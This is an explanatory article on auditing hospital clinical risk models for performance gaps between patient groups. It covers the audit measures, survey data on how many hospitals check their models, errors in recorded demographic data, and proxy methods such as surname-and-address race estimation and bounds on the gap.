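# Auditing deployed clinical AI for performance differences between patient groups

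## What a subgroup audit of a deployed clinical model is

A subgroup audit of a clinical model checks whether a predictive model that a hospital already uses works as well for some groups of patients as for others. These models estimate a patient's risk of, for example, developing sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), dying during the stay, or returning to hospital within a month. The groups are most often defined by race, sex or age, alone or in combination. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 69% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2025, most commonly to predict how an inpatient's condition would develop.

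### From score to action

A risk model takes data from a patient's record, such as age, laboratory results and earlier diagnoses, and returns a score, usually a number between 0 and 1. The hospital or the vendor picks a threshold, and the model flags every patient who scores at or above it. The flag is supposed to lead to some action, such as a nurse checking the patient, a doctor ordering a test or a care team calling after discharge.

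Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, describe a hypothetical hospital where a model scores each diabetes patient's risk of readmission within 30 days. The model flags patients at or above a threshold, and only those patients are enrolled, automatically, in a programme of extra care. More often, a clinician decides whether to act on a flag. An audit can examine the scores, the flags or what staff did in response, and two groups may be treated alike at one of these stages but differently at the next.

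### The measures

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the model flags. If 100 patients develop sepsis and the model flags 80 of them, sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom the model does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the event. When it is low, nurses who answer alerts make many visits to patients who do not have the event.

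Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold. Lowering it makes the model flag more patients, so sensitivity tends to rise and specificity to fall. AUC and calibration use the scores directly, without a threshold. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. It is 0.5 for a model that ranks patients at random and 1 for a model that ranks them perfectly. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur, so about one in five patients with a score of 20% should have the event. Because AUC depends only on the ranking, a model that reported half of each patient's true risk would have the same AUC as one that reported the true risk, but it would be poorly calibrated. Two groups can be equal on one measure and unequal on another, and sometimes no model can make them equal on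 every measure.

### How a good average can hide a failing group

If a system is right about all 90 people from one group in an evaluation and wrong about all 10 from another, its overall accuracy is 90%. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* to show that an overall figure mostly describes the group that supplied most of the data.

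Real data give less extreme results. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, using records from a US hospital. Without retraining it, they then measured its performance on different groups of test patients. AUC was 0.89 overall and 0.86 for Black patients. The gap was larger for the area under the precision-recall curve (roughly, positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity), which was 0.61 overall, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women.

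Some of that drop may have little to do with the model's quality, because the precision-recall area tends to be lower where events are rarer, and 9% of the Black patients died, compared with 13% of all patients. Still, Roller and colleagues found in a significance test that the model did perform better for White than for Black patients, while the difference between men and women could have been due to chance.

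In a hypothetical example, a hospital runs a model that flags patients at risk, then reviews what happened to two groups of patients.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 10,000 | 400 | 10,400 |
| Patients with the event | 500 | 20 | 520 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 14 | 414 |
| Of these, missed | 100 | 6 | 106 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 70% | 79.6% |

A hospital that computed only the last column would see a sensitivity of 79.6%, almost the same as group A's. Even if the model had missed all 20 events in group B, the overall sensitivity would still be 77%.

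The table shows a gap of 10 percentage points. It does not show that the model is worse for group B. To reach 80% there, the model would have had to flag 16 patients instead of 14, and two patients could be bad luck, or a fault in how staff recorded the outcome, or a real weakness of the model. (The table also gives no specificity or positive predictive value, since it leaves out the patients whom the model flagged and who turned out not to have the event.)

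### The steps of an audit

Measuring a model's performance separately for each group is usually called disaggregated evaluation. Herlihy and colleagues credit the term to Barocas and colleagues, who used face recognition as their running example. Their paper in turn cites an earlier one on model cards, which are short documents that report how a model performed in testing. The practice is older than both papers, and Barocas and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration already required separate clinical trial results by race, gender and age.

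Computing the figures is only one part of the work. An audit of a clinical model runs roughly as follows.

1. Fix the question and the groups. The auditors settle which version of the model, which threshold, which period, which measure and which patients they mean. They also decide whether they are testing a definite hypothesis or exploring. Barocas and colleagues reserve the word "confirmatory" for evaluations that state a hypothesis and account for everything else that could affect performance, and they regard most of the well-known evaluations as exploratory.
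2. Link predictions to outcomes and attributes. Each stored score needs an outcome label (the record of whether the event occurred) and demographic metadata (the recorded attributes that place the patient in a group). This can take a long time. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) describes an audit at the University of California Davis of a model that predicts unplanned admissions and emergency visits over the next 12 months. The team used patient data from the year to October 2021 and needed outcomes up to October 2022.
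3. Compute the chosen measure in each group.
4. Quantify the uncertainty, usually with a confidence interval around each group's figure and around the gap.
5. Interpret the gap. Candidates include the model, the outcome labels, the mix of patients in each group and chance.
6. Decide what to do: keep the model, move the threshold, retrain, restrict its use or withdraw it.

The reason for the fourth step is easiest to see in the notation of Herlihy and colleagues. Write m for a measure such as sensitivity and D_a for the whole population from which the patients of group a come. The audit is after the true performance,

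μ_a = m(D_a),

but the hospital has only a sample S_a of those patients, so what it computes is the estimate

Z_a = m(S_a).

The variance of Z_a typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n_a, where n_a is the number of patients in the sample. For sensitivity, the relevant number is smaller because only patients with the event are counted. Group B has 400 patients, but its sensitivity of 70% is calculated from the 20 who had the event.

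Barocas and colleagues avoid the word "audit". They note that in other industries an audit is an official examination with agreed participants and responsibilities. It covers procedures and documents as well as outputs, and a disaggregated evaluation would be one part of it. The six steps go beyond that evaluation because they end in a decision, but most hospital checks would not count as audits in this strict sense.

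### Timing, and who does the work

A post-hoc audit examines the model as it is, usually once it is in use. Testing before release lets a developer hold back a failing model before it harms anyone, but these tests often use patients from hospitals other than those where the model will be used. The standard cautionary example is the sepsis model sold by Epic, the leading US supplier of electronic health records. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) reports that outside validation found an AUC of 0.63, far below the advertised performance. That figure covers all patients together. There is no reason to expect results for single groups to transfer better between hospitals, and they may well transfer worse because they are based on fewer patients.

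Unlike auditing, retraining changes the model's internal parameters, so the results of an earlier audit no longer describe the model in use. An audit may lead to retraining, a new threshold or better record-keeping. A hospital that bought its model from a vendor may be unable to retrain it, but anyone who has the scores, outcomes and group memberships can audit the model without seeing inside it.

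Developers, outside researchers and public bodies can all carry out audits. Developers know how their system fits together and are best placed to repair it, though Barocas and colleagues observe that they seldom publish evaluations of this kind. Outside researchers tend to be more credible, but they often have fewer resources and can usually observe only inputs and outputs. Obermeyer and colleagues were outsiders when they examined the best-known case in medicine, a commercial algorithm for enrolling patients in care management. In 2019 a public body, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared the error rates of commercial face-recognition systems by race, sex, age and country of birth. A medical regulator could test models in the same way, or require others to.

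Hospitals hold the records, see the outcomes and choose how to use the model. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, Runquist (2026) argues that health system leaders have the most direct leverage over disparities because they decide which tools to buy, deploy and monitor. They now face some outside pressure. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for responsible use of AI whose standards include bias reduction and performance monitoring.

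### How common such checks are

Published studies of clinical models rarely include formal fairness tests. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 highly cited articles, 23 on models for cardiovascular disease and 22 on models for COVID-19. None evaluated a fairness metric, a formal measure of how much a model's decisions or errors differ between groups.

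This finding is narrower than it sounds. Rountree and colleagues add that simpler comparisons, such as AUC by sex or race, were "somewhat common" in the same articles, but the formal metric and any discussion of what the differences meant for fairness were missing. They also looked only at much-cited papers on two diseases, and a paper that presents a model doesn't show what hospitals later did with it.

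The main evidence on hospitals comes from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 survey in *Health Affairs* in 2025. They found that 61% of hospitals had evaluated their predictive models for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to a University of Minnesota research brief. MedTech Dive reports that these percentages are based on the 1,696 hospitals that said they used such models, out of 2,425 in the sample.

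*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal analysis of the same survey, reports a higher figure, with 73% of hospitals checking for bias in 2023. The figure is higher because it includes hospitals that had evaluated only a few models, while 44% had evaluated all or most. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also counted only hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models, and found 45%.

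| Hospitals that evaluated their models for | 2023, all or most models | 2023, any models | 2024, all or most models | 2024, any models | 2024, "don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 63% | 80% | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 73% | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Performance after introduction | not asked | not asked | 58% | 79% | 18% |

The figures, from Chang and colleagues, show that hospitals already checking models for bias did more, but few new hospitals started. The share that checked any model barely changed, while the share that checked most of their models rose by 13 percentage points. Resources matter a good deal. In 2024, 62% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system had checked all or most of their models for bias, compared with 31% of independent hospitals.

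These numbers probably overstate how many hospitals carry out anything like the six steps. About half of the hospitals replied, and one person, typically the chief information officer, answered for each. The question gave equal false positive rates across races or medical conditions as an example of what a bias evaluation might examine, but it did not ask which groups the hospital had compared, how many patients they contained or what the hospital had found. The models also include ones that predict missed appointments and unpaid bills. One respondent in five did not know whether anyone had checked for bias, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

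More recent figures should follow. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHAIT Layout* (2026), a guide to the next round of the survey, again lists questions about accuracy, bias and evaluation after deployment, and adds parallel ones about generative AI. Richwine and colleagues' analysis of that round covers which hospitals use AI and for what, but not whether they test it.

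## The demographic data an audit needs

An audit works from a table with one row for each prediction. The score usually comes from the model's log, the outcome from the clinical record, and the patient's race or language from the registration form. Patient and visit identifiers link these records. The patient identifier also shows when several rows belong to one person, which is common. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, tested models on 20,203 hospital encounters from 14,304 patients.

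### What each row has to hold

| Field | What the auditors cannot do without it |
| --- | --- |
| Risk score | Compute AUC or calibration, or see what a different threshold would have done |
| Model version | Tell a fault in the current model from a fault in one the hospital has already replaced |
| Threshold in force | Work out from the scores whom the model flagged, and so compute sensitivity, specificity or positive predictive value |
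| Time of the prediction | Confirm that the score came before the event, or follow a gap over time |
| Whether staff saw the alert | Separate a patient the model missed from a patient whose alert reached nobody |
| Outcome label and its date | Compute any measure of accuracy (only the share of patients flagged in each group is left) |
| Site and device | Tell a difference between groups from a difference between hospitals or machines |
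| Patient's attributes, with their source and date | Form the groups, or judge how far to trust them |

The site field helps auditors distinguish problems at one site from differences in how the model performs between patient groups. Suppose most of the 400 patients in the hypothetical group B attended one small clinic where blood results arrive late, so the model scores everyone there on incomplete data. Without the site field, the clinic's problem would look like a problem with group B.

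Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An planned to check for changes over time in a public dataset of 101,766 US hospital encounters of patients with diabetes. The dataset did not include the year or site of each encounter, so they reported that part of the audit as not done. They also advise marking a field as absent when a hospital never supplied it, because a blank can otherwise be mistaken for a clinical zero. For example, a patient whose hospital does not report earlier admissions could appear to have had none.

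### How attributes get into the record

Patients may report their own race, ethnicity or language on a form, through an online portal or to a clerk. Researchers generally judge other entries against these self-reports, and *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) recommends self-report wherever possible.

Staff often record a patient's race and ethnicity without asking the patient. Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024) note in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* that staff who are uncomfortable asking may enter their best guess. Clerks have relied on a patient's surname or appearance, according to *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, which also cites a survey at two New York clinics where 33% and 22% of patients described themselves differently from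 their records.

Other entries are copied from an earlier record that was itself an assumption. Razieh, Powell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources* that staff in England often do this with ethnicity. They add that the English records do not show whether an entry came from the patient or from staff, so auditors may be unable to fill the source column in their table. The date of each entry also matters, because entries change. *Same ER. Same patient. Different visit. Different race and ethnicity?*, an article from IHPI, a University of Michigan research institute, describes emergency patients whose recorded race or ethnicity differed between visits.

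Sex is usually recorded at registration as male or female. Alderman and colleagues warn that people who prepare datasets sometimes remove patients who fit neither category, which excludes them from every later audit.

Data on disability is worse, since many records have no standard field for it. *Disability disclosure in healthcare settings for individuals with developmental disabilities* reports that US healthcare still lacks standardised collection of this data despite federal mandates. Auditors have to infer disability from diagnoses and notes.

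### How often entries are missing or wrong

In the largest check, Razieh and colleagues linked health records in England to the 2021 census, in which people generally report their own ethnicity. They matched as many as 47.8 million people per source. Hospital records listed ethnicity as "not stated" or "not known" for about a fifth of people. Among people whose hospital record gave an ethnicity, the most recent entry agreed with the census for roughly 86%, with ethnicity divided into 18 categories.

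Agreement varied widely between ethnic groups. In all four health sources, at least 96% of people recorded as White British had given the same answer in the census, compared with 70% to 86% of those recorded as Black African or Black Caribbean. In the hospital and talking-therapy records, only 13% to 19% of people listed as "Other Black" had chosen that category in the census, so a separate result for "Other Black" patients would mostly describe people who had chosen a different category.

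Some missing entries can be filled in. Razieh and colleagues replaced uninformative entries with an informative one from elsewhere in the same person's hospital history. This gave about 6.5 million more people a stated ethnicity and hardly changed agreement with the census. Combining sources also helps. *Consistency, completeness and external validity of ethnicity recording*, a study of 25 million patients in England, found an ethnicity for just over three quarters of them in general practice records and for 92.5% once hospital records were added.

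Freed and colleagues asked 4,333 parents at three Michigan health systems for their child's race and ethnicity and compared the answers with the record. Race was missing from the record for 2% to 10% of children. For *Accuracy of preferred language data in a multi-hospital electronic health record* (2025), Ford, Bodley and colleagues asked 323 inpatients in Toronto, or relatives making decisions for them, which language they preferred for discussing their care. Staff there must ask this at registration. Both studies show that a record can be wrong in two directions.

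| Group | Of people who belong to the group, share recorded in it | Of people recorded in the group, share who belong to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black children, Michigan | 71–91% | 97–98% |
| Hispanic children, Michigan | 33–81% | 68–94% |
| Patients preferring a language other than English, Toronto | 69% (86 of 124) | 92% (86 of 93) |

The Michigan records almost never listed a child as Black by mistake, but at one health system more than a quarter of the Black children were not recorded as Black. The parents and patients in both studies came from a few hospitals, and the Michigan sample was not random, so these rates may not apply elsewhere, but they give a hospital reason to check its own records.

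The evidence on disability is thinner. In a small study, *Diabetes Life Expectancy Prediction Model Inputs and Results From Patient Surveys*, 41% of patients reported some difficulty, such as with bathing or walking a few blocks, that reviewers had not found in their charts. Asking patients directly helps, but who is counted as disabled depends on how the questions are worded. *Counting everyone* tested the six disability questions of the American Community Survey on 1,916 people, nearly all of whom identified as disabled. The questions identified 89% of them. They missed fewer than 1% of people with a sensory disability but 18% of people with a mental illness, so an audit that relied on them would leave many psychiatric patients in the comparison group.

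### What wrong entries do to a gap

A larger version of the hypothetical hospital has 1,000 events, 900 in the majority group and 100 in the minority group. Sensitivity is 80% in the majority group and 70% in the minority group. The records place 5% of the majority patients and 20% of the minority patients in the wrong group.

| Patients with the event | Recorded as majority | Recorded as minority |
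| --- | --- | --- |
| Truly majority | 855 | 45 |
| Truly minority | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 875 | 125 |
| Of these, flagged | 698 | 92 |
| Measured sensitivity | 79.8% | 73.6% |

The true gap in sensitivity is 10 percentage points, but the measured gap is 6.2 because 45 majority patients are recorded as minority patients. The model has higher sensitivity for majority patients, so including them raises the minority group's measured figure.

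With two groups there is a simple rule. Let p_A be the share of patients recorded in group A who belong there, and p_B the same share for group B. Then

measured gap = true gap × (p_A + p_B − 1).

Here p_A is 855/875, or 0.977, and p_B is 80/125, or 0.64, so the audit finds 62% of the true gap. The smaller error rate causes most of this loss because the majority group is so large that 5% of it makes up 45 of the 125 patients recorded as minority. If only those majority patients were in the wrong group, the measured gap would still fall from 10 points to 6.9. If only the 20% of minority patients were, it would be 9.8.

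For the Toronto counts, the rule gives a factor of 0.76. If language were recorded as accurately for patients with the event as for the rest, a true gap of 10 points between language groups would be measured as 7.6 points. Ford and colleagues likewise expect research on language in general to understate differences. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) examines regressions that use an estimate of race with several groups (see the next section on estimating missing attributes). Each group's measured effect becomes a weighted mixture of all groups' true effects, and under certain conditions the differences between groups in predicted outcomes must shrink.

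This assumes that, within each true group, the model flags wrongly recorded patients as often as correctly recorded ones. Otherwise, recording errors can widen the measured gap, narrow it or reverse it. For example, the same 1,000 events could again include 20 of the 100 minority patients recorded in the wrong group, with the majority's records all correct. If the model had flagged all 20, the recorded minority group would have 50 flagged patients out of 80, a sensitivity of 62.5%, and the gap would grow to about 18 points. If it had missed all 20, the group would have 70 flagged patients out of 80, a sensitivity of 87.5%, and the model would seem about 9 points more sensitive for the minority.

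Milder versions of these extreme cases are easy to imagine. Very ill patients may be easy for a model to flag but unable to answer a clerk's questions, so the clerk guesses their demographic details. Or a flag may bring a nurse who corrects the record, which leaves the remaining errors concentrated among patients the model missed. Razieh and colleagues cite a Scottish study in which misclassification hid the high risk of severe COVID-19 among Gypsy and Traveller people, raised the apparent risk in some other groups and lowered it in others.

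Missing entries cause similar problems, because patients without an entry are seldom a random selection. In a Stanford dataset of 129,633 hospital patients, *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019) found elevated mortality in the small group whose race was unknown. Auditors who drop such patients remove a disproportionate number of deaths, which may be the outcome they are measuring. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) therefore treats demographic information as part of the measurement, because the way labels are observed or lost changes both the gaps an audit reports and the remedy it recommends. At a minimum, auditors can report patients of unknown group in a separate row.

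### Differences inside broad categories

Even a correct entry may be too broad. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) used data from 418,000 visits to a Boston hospital's emergency department, where patients could describe themselves as, for example, "Asian" or "Asian - Chinese". They measured how well risk scores predicted three outcomes (admission, death or transfer to intensive care, and a return visit within 72 hours) in four broad groups and in 26 narrower ones.

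For each outcome and each of four performance measures, the researchers compared how much the models' performance varied between the broad groups with how much it varied, on average, within them. In 9 of the 12 comparisons, it varied more within the groups, sometimes more than twice as much. The models did significantly worse on all three outcomes for Brazilian patients, whom the broad categories count as White, than for White patients overall, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve.

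Small groups give noisier figures, which could have produced this result. Movva and colleagues therefore cut the broad groups down to the size of the narrow ones, and the spread between broad groups was still smaller than the spread between narrow ones. Part of the pattern reflects how often the outcomes occurred, but AUC, which does not inherently depend on that rate, also differed significantly within several of the broad groups.

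The study covers one hospital, and only about 20% of its patients gave a narrower category. Patients who gave only a broad category, including 92% of the White patients, were treated as a "narrow" group of their own. The study is good evidence that an audit by broad category can miss large differences, but weak evidence about which groups would do badly at other hospitals.

Movva and colleagues want hospitals to collect narrower categories. Freed and colleagues are more cautious because they think more options leave more room for error. The three health systems they studied offered 6, 17 and 49 racial categories, and the record matched the parents' exact answer for between 41% and 78% of children. After the researchers merged the answers into five or six groups, the match rose to between 79% and 88%. The two positions are compatible if a hospital stores the detailed answers and decides in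 advance how auditors will combine them. However, every split leaves fewer patients in each group and makes the results less precise.

Official categories also change. In March 2024, the US Office of Management and Budget revised the federal standards for data on race and ethnicity. According to Freed and colleagues, the revision replaces two separate questions with one, lets people choose as many answers as they like, and adds a category for Middle Eastern or North African. Federal agencies originally had up to 18 months, until September 2025, to draw up plans. A federal plan does not change a hospital's forms, and state or local rules may differ, so auditors need to know which question each patient answered. Patients who previously had to be classified as White may now have their own category, and that alone could change the performance gap measured for White patients.

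Adding a category does not ensure that patients are recorded under it. One of the Michigan health systems already had a Middle Eastern or North African option, but of the 51 children there whose parents chose it, the records listed only 8 that way and 33 as White. English hospital data lack some categories altogether. They use categories from the 2001 census, which include neither Arab nor Gypsy or Irish Traveller, so an audit based on those data alone cannot examine either group.

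### Fields that nobody recorded

Some health systems do not collect ethnicity at all. Moshawih, Gharaibeh and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning*, built a model of cardiovascular risk from Jordan's national health records, which contain neither ethnicity nor socioeconomic status. They therefore compared performance only between women and men. (The records did give each patient's age, so they could have compared age groups too.)

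They compared performance only by sex, and the difference was large. Sensitivity was 76% in women and 90% in men. Specificity was 80% in women and 49% in men, meaning the model flagged about half of the men who did not develop the disease. This test was done during development, on a sample with equal numbers of patients with and without the disease, and the model still needs external validation before clinical use. Still, a gap this large on the one attribute they examined gives little reason to assume there are no gaps on the attributes missing from the records.

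A collection of X-rays or scans may also hold little information about the patient besides the images. Auditors inside the hospital can usually use an identifier to link an image to the patient's record. Once the identifiers have been removed so that the collection can be shared, outside auditors can compare only the groups that it still labels. Technical details may survive better, so an archive may identify the scanner but not the patient's ethnicity. Alderman and colleagues point to DICOM, the standard format for medical images, as a way to record which device produced each image.

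### Writing down what the data can support

Alderman and colleagues wrote recommendations as part of STANDING Together, an international project on the data used in medical AI. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, and rounds of voting produced 29 recommendations, 18 on documenting datasets and 11 on using them. The recommendations cover data for evaluating and monitoring models as well as training them, so they apply to the data table a hospital uses for an audit.

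A dataset's documentation should state which groups the data contain and which are known to be missing. It should explain how each attribute was obtained, whether anyone merged or altered the categories, and what proportion of entries are "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say". It should also describe how missing data differ between groups and how devices may measure some groups less accurately. Alderman and colleagues give the example of pulse oximeters, which overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin. Users of the data should identify in advance any groups for which a model might perform poorly.

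Alderman and colleagues' recommendations rest on agreement among experts and patients, and following them does not correct inaccurate records. Hospitals can leave items out if they say so and explain why. The most important exception for an audit is for privacy. Where an attribute could identify or endanger someone, the recommendations advise giving only the total number of patients in each group across the whole dataset. Auditors cannot link these totals to individual predictions, so they cannot measure how the model performs for each group.

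## Auditing when demographic data are missing

A hospital that never recorded its patients' race can ask them now or use substitutes from data it already has, such as addresses, surnames and scans. Models that read text can also be tested without any information about patients' groups. The substitutes mostly rely on assumptions that the hospital cannot check without the missing data. If those assumptions are wrong, the measured performance gap can be too large or too small.

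### Neighbourhood measures

Statistical agencies publish figures for small areas, such as average income, a deprivation score or the share of residents in each ethnic group. Auditors use patients' addresses to link each patient to the figures for their area. They can then compare, for example, the model's sensitivity for patients from the poorest and richest areas. The auditors of CHARTwatch, an early-warning system at a Toronto hospital, used neighbourhood measures (see the section on how use of the model alters the data).

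Estimating race from where people live gives every resident of an area the same figures. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) assigned each mortgage applicant the racial make-up of their census tract. For one tract in Alabama, this was 86% White, 10% Black, 2% Hispanic and 1% Asian or Pacific Islander. These percentages don't identify which applicants were Black.

Labelling everyone with their area's majority group can overstate the gap between groups, as Chen and colleagues show with a hypothetical lender. A rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group a and 30 from group b, and a poor one has 30 from group a and 70 from group b. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for group a and 30% for group b, a gap of 40 points, but with majority labels the gap appears to be 100 points.

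Comparing the same two neighbourhoods could also understate a gap between groups. If a clinical model caught 80% of events in group a and 70% in group b wherever the patients lived, its sensitivity would be 77% in one neighbourhood and 73% in the other, a difference of 4 points instead of 10. A difference between areas is a bad estimate of the difference between ethnic groups, though it can be worth knowing for its own sake, since a clinic in a poor district may need fixing.

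### Race estimated from surname and address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, combines a person's surname and address with US census tables to estimate the probability that they belong to each of six racial and ethnic groups. Researchers first developed it for health care, where insurers in particular often lack data on race and ethnicity. In *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care*, a study of a large Massachusetts health plan, 19% of members had reported their race and ethnicity. The researchers used an extended version of BISG to estimate race and ethnicity for the rest.

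Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*, give the rule for a person with surname s who lives in area g:

Pr(r | s, g) = Pr(r | s) × Pr(g | r) / Σ_k [Pr(k | s) × Pr(g | k)].

Pr(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r. Pr(g | r) is the share of all members of group r who live in that area. The denominator sums over all the groups so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here is the calculation for an invented patient, with three groups instead of six.

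| Group | Share of people with the surname | Members of the group who live in the area | Product (per 100,000) | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 60% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.6 | 30% |
| Black | 30% | 4 in 100,000 | 1.2 | 60% |
| Other | 10% | 2 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 10% |

The surname alone suggests a White patient, but the address makes Black the likeliest group.

The rule needs census tables that fit the hospital's patients. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the census often undercounts minority groups and that its surname files omit many of their rarer surnames. The rule also assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a group. Badrinarayanan and colleagues give the likely exception of the surname Kim, which may be more common among Asian Americans in Los Angeles's Koreatown than among those elsewhere.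 *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) corrects for such patterns with voter files, which show where each surname occurs.

The imputed race probabilities are good for the larger groups. *Trends in medical debt in the United States by imputed borrower race* cites concordance statistics (equivalent to AUC) of 0.93 to 0.95 for White, Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander people. Results can be far worse for small groups. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study in which datasets that assigned race by various methods, including imputation, misclassified more than 80% of the people who called themselves American Indian or Alaska Native.

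### From probabilities to a gap

Good probabilities do not guarantee a good estimate of the gap. The simplest way to use them is to assign each patient to the likeliest group. The invented patient would then count as Black, and the 40% chance that this is wrong would drop out of the calculation. Alternatively, auditors can weight by probability, so that the patient counts as 0.6 of a Black patient, 0.3 of a White one and 0.1 of another. The sensitivity for group r becomes

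Σ_i (P_ir × F_i) / Σ_i P_ir,

where the sums run over patients with the event, P_ir is the probability that patient i belongs to group r, and F_i is 1 if the model flagged the patient and 0 if it did not.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with the event, 800 in group A and 200 in group B. The model's true sensitivity is 80% in group A and 70% in group B. The auditors know only each patient's district and the mix of groups in each district. Group A makes up 90% of the 800 patients with the event in the north and 40% of the 200 in the south. The audit's result depends on why the model does worse for group B.

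| Cause of the gap | True gap | Gap after assigning the likeliest group | Gap after weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| District only: sensitivity is 82% in the north and 62% in the south for both groups | 10 points | 20 points | 10 points |
| Group only: sensitivity is 80% for A and 70% for B in both districts | 10 points | 5 points | 2.5 points |

Assigning puts every northern patient in group A and every southern patient in group B, so the auditors compare districts instead of groups. Weighting gets the first row exactly right because the model does equally well for both groups within each district.

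Chen and colleagues proved the general condition. With enough data, weighting gives the true gap if the result is unrelated to group among people with the same proxy values (here, the same district). Otherwise the error in a group's figure is

weighted figure − true figure = −E[Cov(G, F | Z)] / Pr(G = 1),

where G is 1 for members of the group and Z is the proxy. If group B does worse than its neighbours from group A in every district, the covariance for group B is negative, and weighting makes its figure too high. In the second row of the table, group B's measured sensitivity is 76% instead of 70%, and group A's is 78.5% instead of 80%. This is the case an auditor should worry about most, since it hides a model that fails a group everywhere.

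The error from assigning each patient to a group is harder to predict. Assignment exaggerates the gap when both groups do better in areas dominated by the advantaged group and the disadvantaged group does at least as well as the advantaged group there. It understates the gap when both conditions are reversed. When only one is reversed, the two errors partly cancel, and the net error depends on how certain auditors must be of a patient's group before assigning it.

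Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications for which they knew the applicants' race. Assigning applicants to groups by census tract exaggerated the gaps in approval rates, while weighting understated them. Requiring more certainty before assigning an applicant to a group made the exaggeration worse, and a 90% cut-off left 63% of applicants in no group.

The error can be large even when surnames are available. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) tests methods on North Carolina's voter file, where voters report their own race. The true gap between Black and White voters in registration as Democrats was 54.6 points, but the most popular BISG method estimated 24.1. The paper's own method, which assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and area, estimated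 48.5. That assumption is fairly plausible for a clinical model that never receives the surname, but it can fail where a broad category such as "Asian" combines populations with different surnames and different health.

### Bounds on the gap

Auditors who trust none of these assumptions can still work out the range of gaps consistent with the data, which statisticians call a partial identification set. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) proved that even unlimited data cannot narrow this range to a single value unless the proxies perfectly predict either the group or the results.

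The second row of the table illustrates where the range comes from. That hospital's model missed 168 of the 800 events in the north and 52 of the 200 in the south. Group B had 80 of the events in the north, and the model could have missed any number of them. Group B also had 120 of the events in the south, and the model could have missed up to 52 of them. In total, the model missed between 0 and 132 of group B's 200 events.

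If the model missed none of the patients with the event in group B, its sensitivity is 100% in group B and 72.5% in group A. If it missed 132 of them, its sensitivity is 34% in group B and 89% in group A. The data are therefore consistent with sensitivity in group B being anywhere from 27.5 percentage points higher than in group A to 55 points lower. The range would be wider in a real hospital, which would also be unsure how many of the patients with the event belonged to each group.

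Kallus and colleagues found similarly wide ranges in mortgage data when they used county and income as proxies. The ranges contained the true gaps but also included zero. Their ranges were more informative for an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, which they tested on 4,891 White, Black and Asian patients. There, the proxies were genetic variants that predict both race and the right dose. The ranges showed that the algorithm was less likely to recognise the need for a high dose in Asian patients than in others, but they did not establish the direction of the gap between White and Black patients.

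Few hospitals have genetic data on all their patients, and such data are more sensitive than self-reported race. With ordinary proxies, the bounds will mostly be useful as a warning against trusting a single figure.

### Race predicted from medical images

Even when scans come without names or addresses, models can infer a patient's self-reported race from the images, which clinicians cannot do (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*). An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), gives AUCs for recognising Black patients of 0.95 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, and 0.96 to 0.98 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data. The AUC for mammograms was 0.84.

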